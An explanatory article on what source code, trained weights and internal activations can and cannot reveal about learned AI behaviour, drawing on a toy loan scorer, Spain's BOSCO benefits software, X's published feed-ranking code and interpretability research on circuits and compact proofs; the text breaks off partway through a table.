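# What source code, weights and internals can and cannot explain about learned AI behaviour

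## What it means to explain a learned system's behaviour

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems now in use get their behaviour from training. Instead of writing a rule for each answer, engineers write a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until the system does well on a set of examples. Those numbers then determine most of what the system does. A person with full access can read every number and still not know why the system gave one answer and not another. Computer scientists and philosophers have worked on this problem for about a decade. It is difficult partly because asking "why" can mean asking several different questions.

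Those questions matter more now that trained systems help make decisions about people's lives. Legge (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, lists housing, hiring and healthcare among the areas where AI guides outcomes. Several US states have used COMPAS, a program that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole (Walmsley, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how one company can build a customer-service chatbot on another company's AI system, so many products may depend on a single trained model that their makers did not help train. Sometimes AI isn't used at all because its decisions can't be explained. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to be able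 to explain their decisions.

### Written programs and trained ones

In ordinary software, a behaviour traces back to somebody's decision. Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that if a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, that is because a programmer put the function there. The same was true of an older style of AI built from explicit rules. People supplied the rules and the data, the computer applied the rules, and anyone could explain an output by inspecting the rules and deriving it. Machine learning, according to Walmsley, reverses this process. People supply the data, and the computer works out the mapping from inputs to outputs.

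Developers still make many of the decisions that shape a learned system. According to Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they choose the kind of system (such as a neural network or a decision tree), the learning algorithm, and the environment or data from which the system learns. They do not choose the final values of the system's adjustable numbers, so they do not fully determine how it solves the problem. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". This describes the numbers well, but it is misleading if taken to mean that nobody made choices.

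*Source code* is the instructions people wrote to build, train and run a system. *Weights* are the numbers that training sets and that determine what the trained model computes. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers a model produces while it processes one input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. *Internals* are the weights and activations together. In a neural network, the design behind most current AI, data pass through layers of simple connected units, and a weight is the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model whose first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The model does this without a programmer having written an edge detector. *Learned behaviour* is what a system does because of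 its training, where no one wrote a rule for it.

The gap between a system's code and its learned behaviour is easiest to see in a tiny model. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a single file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a miniature language model, a system that produces text one piece at a time. The file holds the architecture, the training loop and the loop that generates text; Karpathy regards the rest of what large developers do as "just efficiency". The script learns from about 32,000 personal names and then makes up new ones. The model has 4,192 adjustable numbers, according to *the annotated microgpt*. As *MicroGPT Visualized* explains, each starts out small and random, and at every training step the program calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the error, then adjusts it to reduce the error. Julio, in *Demystifying AI*, points out that a user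 can replace the names with other text without changing the rest of the code. The same instructions then produce a different model, so someone who understood all 200 lines but had never seen the data could not say what the trained model would write.

Developers of large models are not much better placed than outsiders to explain how the models behave. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that the company's models learn in training as "inscrutable to us".

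### A loan scorer

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model that has only three weights, which a training program has fitted to the records of past borrowers. The bank approves any application that scores 1.0 or more. One applicant has an income of 30 thousand, one missed payment and two years at the current address.

| Input | Weight | Applicant's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
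| Income, in thousands | 0.04 | 30 | 1.2 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Years at the address | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | | | **0.6** |

The score is 0.6, and the bank refuses the loan.

In this example, the source code is the program that fitted the weights, plus a few lines that multiply, add and compare. The weights are 0.04, −0.8 and 0.1. The activations for this applicant are 1.2, −0.8, 0.2 and their sum. Nobody at the bank typed in the weights, but a person there picked the cut-off of 1.0, so the refusal comes from both a learned score and a written rule. Commercial AI products combine learned and written parts in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, in which developers combine models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

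A real lender's model would probably be more complex. Zednik, who also uses a loan risk assessor as a running example, expects such a system to combine its inputs in non-linear ways and to sort applicants by abstract categories of its own. For illustration, Zednik supposes that these categories resemble character traits. The system might class someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy, and therefore risky, where a bank employee would notice nothing. In the three-weight scorer, each weight belongs to a quantity with a plain name, and a pocket calculator is enough to check the result. The scorer is useful as an example because complexity can't be the reason if something about the refusal is still puzzling once all the numbers are known.

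### Four questions in one

And something does remain. The applicant who asks "why was I refused?" may want to know any of four things.

*Which computation ran?* The scorer performed three multiplications and a sum, then compared the result with 1.0. That answer is complete for this system, but it would satisfy fewer applicants than any other kind of explanation.

Which inputs made the difference depends on the comparison. Compared with someone who has the same income and the same two years at the address but no missed payments, and who scores 1.4, the applicant was refused because of the missed payment. Compared with someone who has an income of 40 thousand and an otherwise identical file, and who scores exactly 1.0, the applicant was refused because of income. Both statements are true, so a bank that names one factor in its letter has chosen a comparison, perhaps without realising it. Philosophers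 call such explanations contrastive. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists them as one of several kinds, along with explanations that appeal to laws of nature and those that appeal to what a part is for, such as saying that the heart pumps blood.

*Why did training produce these weights?* The explanation lies in the records of past borrowers and the procedure that fitted the weights to them, not in the model's arithmetic. Perhaps people with missed payments defaulted more often. Perhaps people who had stayed at one address for years repaid more reliably, or at least did so in the one town where the bank used to lend. Amazon trained a tool for shortlisting job applicants on many years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool came to mark down CVs that contained keywords relating to women, and Amazon scrapped it. Walmsley stresses that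 this need not reflect any explicit prejudice in the designers. A list of the tool's weights might have revealed the penalty, but only the hiring history in the training data explains why it was there.

An applicant who asks whether the refusal was right may mean that the prediction was wrong and they would have repaid the loan. Or they may mean that the law forbids lenders to count years at an address, or that counting them is unfair to people who move for work. None of these objections depends on how the system produced the score, and a full account of the causes can leave them unresolved, because explaining a result is different from justifying it.

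To answer the questions about the computation, the inputs or the training, we need a *causal explanation*, an account of what produced a result. To answer whether the refusal was right, we need a *justification*, reasons why the result is correct, permitted or fair. Everyday English uses "because" for both, which makes it easy to offer one in place of the other. For example, if a bank writes "We refused the loan because the score was 0.6" in a letter, the sentence is true as a statement of cause but reads like a justification.

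### Marr's three levels

Explanations can also be sorted by level. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The scorer computes a weighted sum because the bank wants a number that tracks how likely people are to repay. The middle level is how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm that gets from one to the other. The scorer could hold its numbers in decimal or binary form and add the three contributions in any order, with the same result. The bottom level is the physical form, which could be a chip in a data centre or a clerk with a pencil. Marr held that the levels are only loosely coupled, so some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of them. For example,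 if a faulty memory chip had corrupted the score, the explanation for the refusal would be physical, and reasoning about credit risk would not reveal it.

Marr's own example is a supermarket cash register. Shoppers expect that the order of the goods will not affect the bill, that buying nothing costs nothing, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together with a rule about paying for the goods in two piles, these expectations define addition and no other operation, so the top level determines exactly what the register should compute. In a trained scorer, by contrast, no such set of rules yields the −0.8 for a missed payment. That figure came from data, and data on other borrowers would have given a different one. Marr's "why" also concerns only whether a computation suits the task, and a scorer can suit the bank's purposes while treating applicants unfairly.

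People know most about large language models at the top level. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that developers define the training objective explicitly, whereas the algorithms are learned. The objective alone can explain some odd behaviour. These models first learn to predict the next piece of a text, so McCoy and colleagues reasoned that they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, a model from 2023, behaved as they predicted. Asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This explanation doesn't require looking inside the model, but it also doesn't reveal what steps GPT-4 took when it counted. Those steps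 belong to the middle level, where raw access to the internals helps surprisingly little. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that, without some way of interpreting the internals, one can only call the model's lists of numbers its representations and the whole run of the network its algorithm. Because that description fits every network, it doesn't explain how any particular one works.

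### Who is asking

What counts as a good explanation depends partly on who wants it. Zednik takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys the idea that a system is opaque only to someone who lacks the relevant knowledge, and applies it to a loan system. The teller who enters the data needs to know the inputs and outputs. The regulator needs to know whether the system has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk. Engineers need to know how the system turns inputs into outputs, because they may have to change it. Applicants, on this account, should ask which facts about them counted, but they have no comparable claim to the inner workings, which belong to the provider. Williams and colleagues, writing about research, reach a compatible view. They argue that no single way of dividing a network into parts is the true one, and that a division useful for controlling outputs may be of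 little use for detecting deception.

Zednik's matching of people to questions is probably too neat. Suppose the teller had entered the applicant's one missed payment twice, giving a score of −0.2. Telling the applicant that income, missed payments and years at the address all counted would not have helped, because the error was in the value the teller typed, and Zednik assigns that kind of detail to the teller.

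## What source code shows, for written rules and for trained models

People who want to understand an automated decision often ask for the source code first. How much they can learn from it depends on whether people wrote the decision rule or a model learned it in training. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code of a program whose rules people had written. The social network X published the code for a feed in which a trained model does most of the ranking.

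### BOSCO, a program with written rules

Spain's Ministry for the Ecological Transition runs BOSCO, the program that decides which households get a discount on their electricity bills. The program's rules are supposed to match the eligibility regulations. After the government tightened those regulations, existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), puts the number approved at close to 1.5 million. The old scheme had 2.4 million recipients, and an estimated 4.5 million households met the criteria. The shortfall alone doesn't prove that BOSCO was faulty, since many households may never have applied.

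Some applicants BOSCO turned down complained to Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies. One was a widowed pensioner who had applied on the ground of low income. The regulations allowed widowed pensioners the discount even if their income was above the limit, but BOSCO rejected the application automatically. Civio asked the ministry for the source code in 2018. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted Civio the technical documentation and test results, but not the code. The ministry's documents included a functional analysis, which describes what a program is meant to do, and a set of use cases. That year, Civio revealed errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from getting the discount, according to its paper *Towards transparency of automated decisions*.

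Civio could do this without the code because it needed only the regulation, the pensioner's circumstances and the program's answer. If the regulation grants the discount and the program refuses it, something has gone wrong. But the comparison doesn't show where the fault is. BOSCO might test income first, stop there and never reach the rule for widowed pensioners, or its rules might be correct but the pension records it consults out of date. A programmer could check the first possibility by reading the code. They might also find errors in cases that nobody had complained about, which is the reason Civio gives for wanting the rest.

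A court of first instance refused access in December 2021, and the National High Court did the same in April 2024. Both courts relied on intellectual property and security. One official had argued that if the code were public, someone could mine cryptocurrency at the ministry's headquarters.

The Supreme Court overruled them on 11 September 2025, in judgment 1119/2025. Derecho Artificial, a Spanish legal site, calls the ruling the first binding precedent to bring the source code of public software under the right of access to public information. According to Civio, the judges gave weight to the fact that BOSCO made decisions itself instead of advising an official, and that it gave no reasons for them. They also considered that a single error in the program could deny help to thousands of people, while a clerk's mistake affects one, and that no independent authority supervised programs of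 this kind.

The judges held that courts must weigh the right of access against specific risks, and that the government had not shown any. It had pointed only to a possible harm to intellectual property, which has weaker protection when a public body owns the software and does not sell it. The judges also reasoned that designers can generally foresee the security risks of openness, and that outside scrutiny can reveal unnoticed vulnerabilities. The code contains no applicants' personal data. The ruling concerns what the public may know about a program, which is separate from the European and American duties to explain a decision to the person it affects.

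According to Civio's management report for 2025, the government still had not handed over the code at the end of that year, despite the ruling. Civio made enforcement one of its tasks for 2026. Up to the end of 2025, the public had learned about BOSCO's errors from complaints and documents, not from the code.

### X's feed, ranked by a trained model

X published code for its "For You" feed, the timeline that users see by default, on 20 January 2026. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) went through the repository. For each request, one part of the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches the rest of the network for posts the user might like. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts containing words the user has muted. Next, a model named Phoenix estimates how likely this user is to take each of 15 actions on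 each post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Finally the system combines the estimates into one score:

Score = Σ (weighting of action *i* × estimated probability of action *i*)

It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts and shows those at the top. X sets the formula's weightings in a configuration file. They are different from Phoenix's *weights*, which come from training.

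The January release gave the formula but omitted the values of the weightings, the trained weights and the training data. It also omitted the code for recommending advertisements, which Musk, who owns X, had promised. X described the published model as representative of its internal one except for some scaling optimisations.

Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) collected objections from academics. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and said that outsiders could not use it for auditing or oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted to see the training data, because a model that learns from biased data may stay biased whatever else its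 designers do. X said it had left out the weightings "for security reasons". Musk conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" but argued that the public could watch X improve it, and that no other social media company offered as much. Engadget agreed that X was the only major network to publish parts of its recommendation code. That comparison is a fair defence against a charge of unusual secrecy, but it does not answer Thickstun's complaint that the published code cannot be used for auditing or oversight.

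In 2023, when X was still called Twitter, it published an earlier ranker with its weightings. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75. Lazzaroni describes that older system as adding up the actual likes and shares. This seems to overstate the change, because the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes the 2023 formula as already using predicted probabilities. X therefore used learned predictions before 2026, although it now relies on them more.

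Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, thinks this shift matters politically. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he argues that earlier code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas any such preference would now sit inside the trained model. If angry posts attract more replies, a model trained to predict replies will promote them without anyone writing an instruction to do so. Wiedemann also asserts that the model does favour right-wing content. The January code can neither support nor refute that claim. Testing it would require the trained model or a careful study of what the feed shows people.

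Later releases filled some of the gaps. In notes dated 15 May 2026, X (2026) announced a small, two-layer pre-trained version of Phoenix, along with code for placing advertisements and classifying posts. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Aras found that 16 of the files relied on a shared module that X had not published, so the part of the program that assembles the feed would not compile. The prompts for the Grok-based classifiers were also missing.

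On 13 August 2026 X published the weightings, the filtering code and the code that trains and runs Phoenix. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weightings. The table below applies four of them to one post and one viewer. The probabilities are invented, because in the real system Phoenix produces them.

| Action | X's weighting | Assumed probability | Contribution to the score |
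|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
| **Score** | | | **0.128** |

If Phoenix instead predicted a 0.1% chance of a report, that row would contribute −0.234 and the score would fall to −0.094. The post would probably disappear from this viewer's feed, even though none of the published numbers had changed.

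Some users quickly misread the weightings, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. X clarified the next day that the weightings multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weighting they would hardly affect the score. Even a rule that people set by hand can be hard to interpret when its inputs come from a trained model.

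According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X did not release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because spammers could use them to avoid detection. For outside experiments, X supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations of Phoenix.

### A rule, or a way of getting one

Because BOSCO's code contains the decision rule, a programmer with the code and one applicant's records can work through the conditions by hand, reach the same answer as the program, and identify the condition that decided it. If that condition contradicts the regulation, the programmer has found the error.

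Now suppose the same programmer has all of X's August code, one post and one user's history. The programmer can apply the filters and knows how to calculate the final sum, but first needs the probability that this user will reply to this post, and no line of the code gives it. The code specifies how to adjust Phoenix's weights to fit past behaviour and how to run Phoenix once they are set, but the learned rule itself is in the weights.

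X offers some evidence that the procedure is genuine. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports X's statement that outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix before the August release, which suggests that the published code works. The statement is much weaker evidence about anyone's feed, because training the same code on different data produces different weights, as with Karpathy's miniature model.

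Much of X's filtering, though, works like BOSCO. Posts with certain safety labels, for example, remain visible to the author's followers but are not recommended to strangers. In August X began testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels on their account and posts. A user who finds such a label can look up the rule and learn why their posts have stopped reaching new readers. But if the label came from one of the unpublished Grok systems, the user still won't know why the post received it.

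### Neither necessary nor sufficient

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and six co-authors, makes the best-known case against relying on disclosure. It argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated process is fair, and that it may do harm if it exposes private information or helps people cheat the system. X gives the risk of cheating as its reason for withholding its Grok classifiers.

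They argue that source code is "not sufficient" partly because it is difficult to read, even for experts. Heartbleed, a flaw in the security software OpenSSL, is an example. A computer could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The code did not check the claim, so the server returned the message plus whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, remarks published by the research institute Data & Society, the technology scholar danah boyd points out that the flaw entered the code in 2011 and went unnoticed until 2014. Hundreds of thousands of web servers depended on that code, anyone could read it, and everybody agreed on what it ought to do. A program for allocating benefits or ranking posts will usually have fewer expert readers and less agreement about the right result.

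Heartbleed shows that a program being open to inspection does not prove that anyone has inspected it well. It does not show that publication is useless, because outsiders eventually found the flaw, and the Spanish judges were counting on that kind of scrutiny.

Published code may also differ from the code in use, so a repository cannot establish what X's servers are running. Musk seems to have recognised this problem in July 2026, when he promised to open the whole codebase and invite third parties to check it against the live system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Kroll and colleagues add that reviewing code works particularly badly for machine learning, because the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned from the data.

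Kroll and colleagues say "not necessary" because cryptography offers another way to check a decision. Before making any decisions, an organisation publishes a *commitment*, a short string of characters computed from its secret rule. The string doesn't reveal the rule, but it prevents the organisation from switching to a different one later without being detected. With each decision, the organisation supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets a checker confirm, without seeing the rule, that applying the committed rule to this person's data gave this result. They call the resulting guarantee *procedural regularity*, meaning that the organisation fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

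BOSCO partly supports Kroll and colleagues' position, since Civio found errors without the code. But procedural regularity doesn't ensure that the rule itself is right. If BOSCO had applied one mistaken rule to every widowed pensioner, each refusal would have come with a valid proof that the rule was followed. Kroll and colleagues also want designers to prove that a rule meets stated requirements, but someone must first think of those requirements. Reading the code is one way to find mistakes that nobody thought to rule out.

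In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell separates three sources of opacity in algorithms. Companies or states may deliberately keep them secret, most people can't read code, and in machine learning at scale, a model's weights need not match steps in human reasoning. This distinction helps explain why disclosure works so differently for BOSCO and Phoenix. Disclosure deals with secrecy. An applicant who can't read BOSCO's code can then ask someone who can, and little should remain hidden. But a skilled reader who has Phoenix's code, and even its weights, still faces the mismatch between the model's calculations and human reasoning.

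### What the code of a learned system still reveals

X's releases show choices that people at X made about how to rank posts. They suggest that Boyd went too far in 2016 in claiming that, even with the code of Facebook's News Feed, "you'd know nothing without the data". The formula alone shows that X ranks posts by the individual viewer's predicted reactions, and that accuracy, for example, is not among the 15 predictions. The August values show how much X wants each reaction. A share by copied link has 40 times the weight of a like. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow, and a separate mechanism lifts some recent posts by authors with few followers to around the fifteenth position in the feed.

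Code also shows what information a system collects. In the May release, Aras found a step that guesses the user's gender and attaches a confidence score, and fields that record a post's quality and a "slop score". The code also puts a post at the top of the feed if a request names it for that purpose. Aras notes that a field's presence doesn't establish what the live system does with it. A regulator could still ask X about the gender guess, which it might not have known about without the code.

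Such findings also clarify the developer's own summary. X writes in its notes that it has removed "most heuristics" from the system, along with every hand-engineered feature, meaning inputs that engineers design to signal relevance. The same notes list a dozen filters that people wrote. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the first might think that the model decides everything.

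Kroll argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that no software system is wholly beyond understanding, because people build it for a purpose, choose its inputs and decide that it works well enough to use. Kroll warns policymakers not to accept inscrutability as an excuse. Instead of demanding an explanation of every output, they should require developers to record their assumptions, their choices and their reasons for thinking the system adequate. This is convincing as a point about responsibility, since X can't disown its weightings on the ground that Phoenix is complicated. But such records would explain why X built the ranker it did, and an author who asked why a post ranked low may not accept that as an answer.

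### Rice's theorem and fixed networks

Mathematics also limits what anyone can learn from a program's text. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The property of approving at least one applicant shows why. Suppose someone had a method for deciding whether any given program has this property. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P and then approves everybody. The new program approves someone only if P finishes, so the method would also decide whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

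The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it does not prevent people from proving things about a particular program, such as a neural network. For each input, a trained network with fixed weights carries out a set number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps and then stops, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can find its output. If input length is limited, the number of possible inputs is finite, and in principle a person could answer any question about the network's outputs by trying every input.

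Scoring every possible input is practical for the three-weight loan scorer. With incomes from 0 to 999 thousand, and up to 99 missed payments and 99 years at an address, there are 10 million possible applicants, and a laptop could score them all in seconds. A language model that accepts up to 1,000 pieces of text from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The theorem becomes relevant again if a model can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory. For a ranker like Phoenix, the main obstacles are the number of inputs and the work needed to analyse the weights. Someone who has the code but not the weights can't compute any of Phoenix's outputs.

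## What the complete weights show

A person with both the code and the weights of X's Phoenix model can compute values that the code alone doesn't determine, such as the predicted probability that a particular user will reply to a particular post. Using a model's weights also requires its architecture (how its parts connect), code that runs it and, for a language model, the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces, called *tokens*, that the model processes.

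In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues describe what researchers gain from having the complete weights. One gain is a fixed version of the model, whereas companies that offer a model only over the internet can change or withdraw it. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions, and both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available. Researchers who hold the weights can also run the model without the hidden instructions and filters of the product around it, and see the probability it assigns to every possible next token. A hospital could then read the probability the model assigns to each diagnosis, which might not match the figure the model would give if asked in words. Reruns may still differ, because hardware,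 software versions and any rounding of the weights can alter the output.

Anyone with the weights can also read every activation and change any number. In the three-weight loan scorer, setting the weight on missed payments to zero raises the refused applicant's score from 0.6 to 1.4, and the bank approves the loan. This is an *intervention*, which means changing an internal value to see how the output changes. It shows that, for this applicant, the penalty made the difference between approval and refusal. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on any of a language model's billions of weights. But Michaelov and colleagues judge that open weights are only "sometimes" enough for studying a model's mechanisms, because such work may also need the training data or the training code.

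### Simulation and explanation

The most complete record of how a model reached an output is a trace of every operation it performed. In a *dense* model, which uses all its weights for every token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A dense model with 32 billion weights performs about 64 billion operations per token, plus some work that grows with the length of the text. A person checking one operation per second without a break would need about 2,000 years for a single token. A 500-token answer takes about 32 trillion operations.

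A computer can search a long trace quickly, but nothing in the trace marks which numbers mattered. When the model gives a true answer and a false answer of the same length to prompts of the same length, the two traces list essentially the same operations in the same order, with different numbers. Each trace also covers only one input, and changing a single word of the prompt can change almost every number after it.

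*Simulating* a model means reproducing what it does, while *explaining* an output means identifying what it depended on, in a form that carries over to other cases. Simulation can answer precise what-if questions. A bank that wants to know whether an applicant's address affected a refusal can change the address and run the model again. Repeating this for thousands of applicants may reveal a pattern, but the bank still won't know what inside the model produces it, or whether it will hold for applicants unlike those it tried.

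### Experiments on a fully known chip

Neuroscientists lack complete data about brains, and many hope that having it would bring understanding. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observed that researchers already know every connection in an artificial network, its learning rule and all its training examples, but still have to ask what understanding the network would mean. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested that hope by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level.

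Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the silicon, mapped about 3,500 transistors and their connections, and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a "behaviour" of the chip.

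In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. No transistor in the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, although a researcher who found that last group in a brain might report that some cells were. The transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders, which the games use in different ways.

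Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions identified several links correctly, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other small stores. A summary of activity across the whole chip recovered its clock signal and the signal for reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed the chip's basic cycle of fetching an instruction, decoding it, passing numbers to an arithmetic unit, storing the result and starting again.

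Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches the field was using. Their simulations covered only ten seconds of each game, and they think they would have learned more from experiments that isolated a single computation. Knowing in advance that the chip contained adders would also have helped, because they could have searched for them. Researchers studying a trained network rarely have that kind of knowledge, because no engineer designed its parts.

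### Whether a short description exists

The chip has a compact description that students learn from textbooks, but a trained network may have no such description. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They think people understand the code far better than the trained network, and may always do so.

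Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, where any small set of rules leaves much of good play unexplained. Recognising objects may be more like Go, because it depends on a great many facts that don't follow from any general principle. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. At the time, engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken networks were unreadable.

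The recipe is short only because it leaves out the data, as Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge. It is therefore better at explaining how such networks come to work than why one of them classified a particular cat as a dog.

The best reply to Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism is that explaining one behaviour does not require summarising everything the network has learned. A dictionary cannot be condensed to a page, but describing how to look up a word takes only a sentence. A network could likewise store thousands of arbitrary facts and use one simple procedure to retrieve them. There is also some evidence that training can favour simplicity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls at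 the same time. Networks therefore do not always become more complicated as they improve, though the result may still be too complicated for a person to follow. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that someone may eventually find a meaningful description of an ImageNet network.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a network contains a simple procedure, researchers still have to find it. They often look for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. They usually do this by switching parts off or altering them and watching how the output changes. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how the difficulty of such searches grows with network size. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks that also form part of transformers.

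Suppose a researcher has one input and wants a circuit of at most 20 neurons that reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are switched off. The researcher can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one is harder because a network of only 100 neurons has about 10^30 subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-complete*, which places it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the cases grow. A fast method for one would yield a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists doubt that any exists.

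If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem falls into a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit then means showing that no input produces a mismatch.

| What the researcher wants to find | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
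| A limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast method exists | Unknown |
| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Fast method exists | Unknown |

The problems in the first two rows remain difficult even for shallow networks, and even when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

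The last row shows what a researcher can find with little computation. One way is to delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit reproduces the output and fails without that neuron, but it may contain many neurons that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known automated method, which removes components that make little difference, tends to find circuits like this. That would explain why such circuits often include unnecessary parts and stop matching the model on new inputs.

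All these hardness results concern the worst case. If NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as is usually assumed, then no fast method works for every network. But the networks on which a method fails may be very different from trained ones. Engineers regularly solve large practical instances of other NP-complete problems, and circuit questions about a single input can be translated into one of those problems. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they doubt it because current methods so often give unfaithful or inconsistent results. The question is still open for typical trained networks, and a circuit may not need to be the smallest one to be useful.

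### Understanding as a shorter proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggested judging an account of how a model works by using it to prove that the model reaches some minimum accuracy. The more the account explains, the less the proof has to check case by case.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each model had one attention head, a component that decides how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output. They found that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 60 gets about 3.4 times as much as 59. The head then copies what it attends to, so the model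 usually outputs the largest number.

This account lets a proof skip most of the inputs. For example, the team proved that checking only inputs with at most three different numbers is enough to cover every input. An even shorter proof groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | About 141 trillion | 99.92% |
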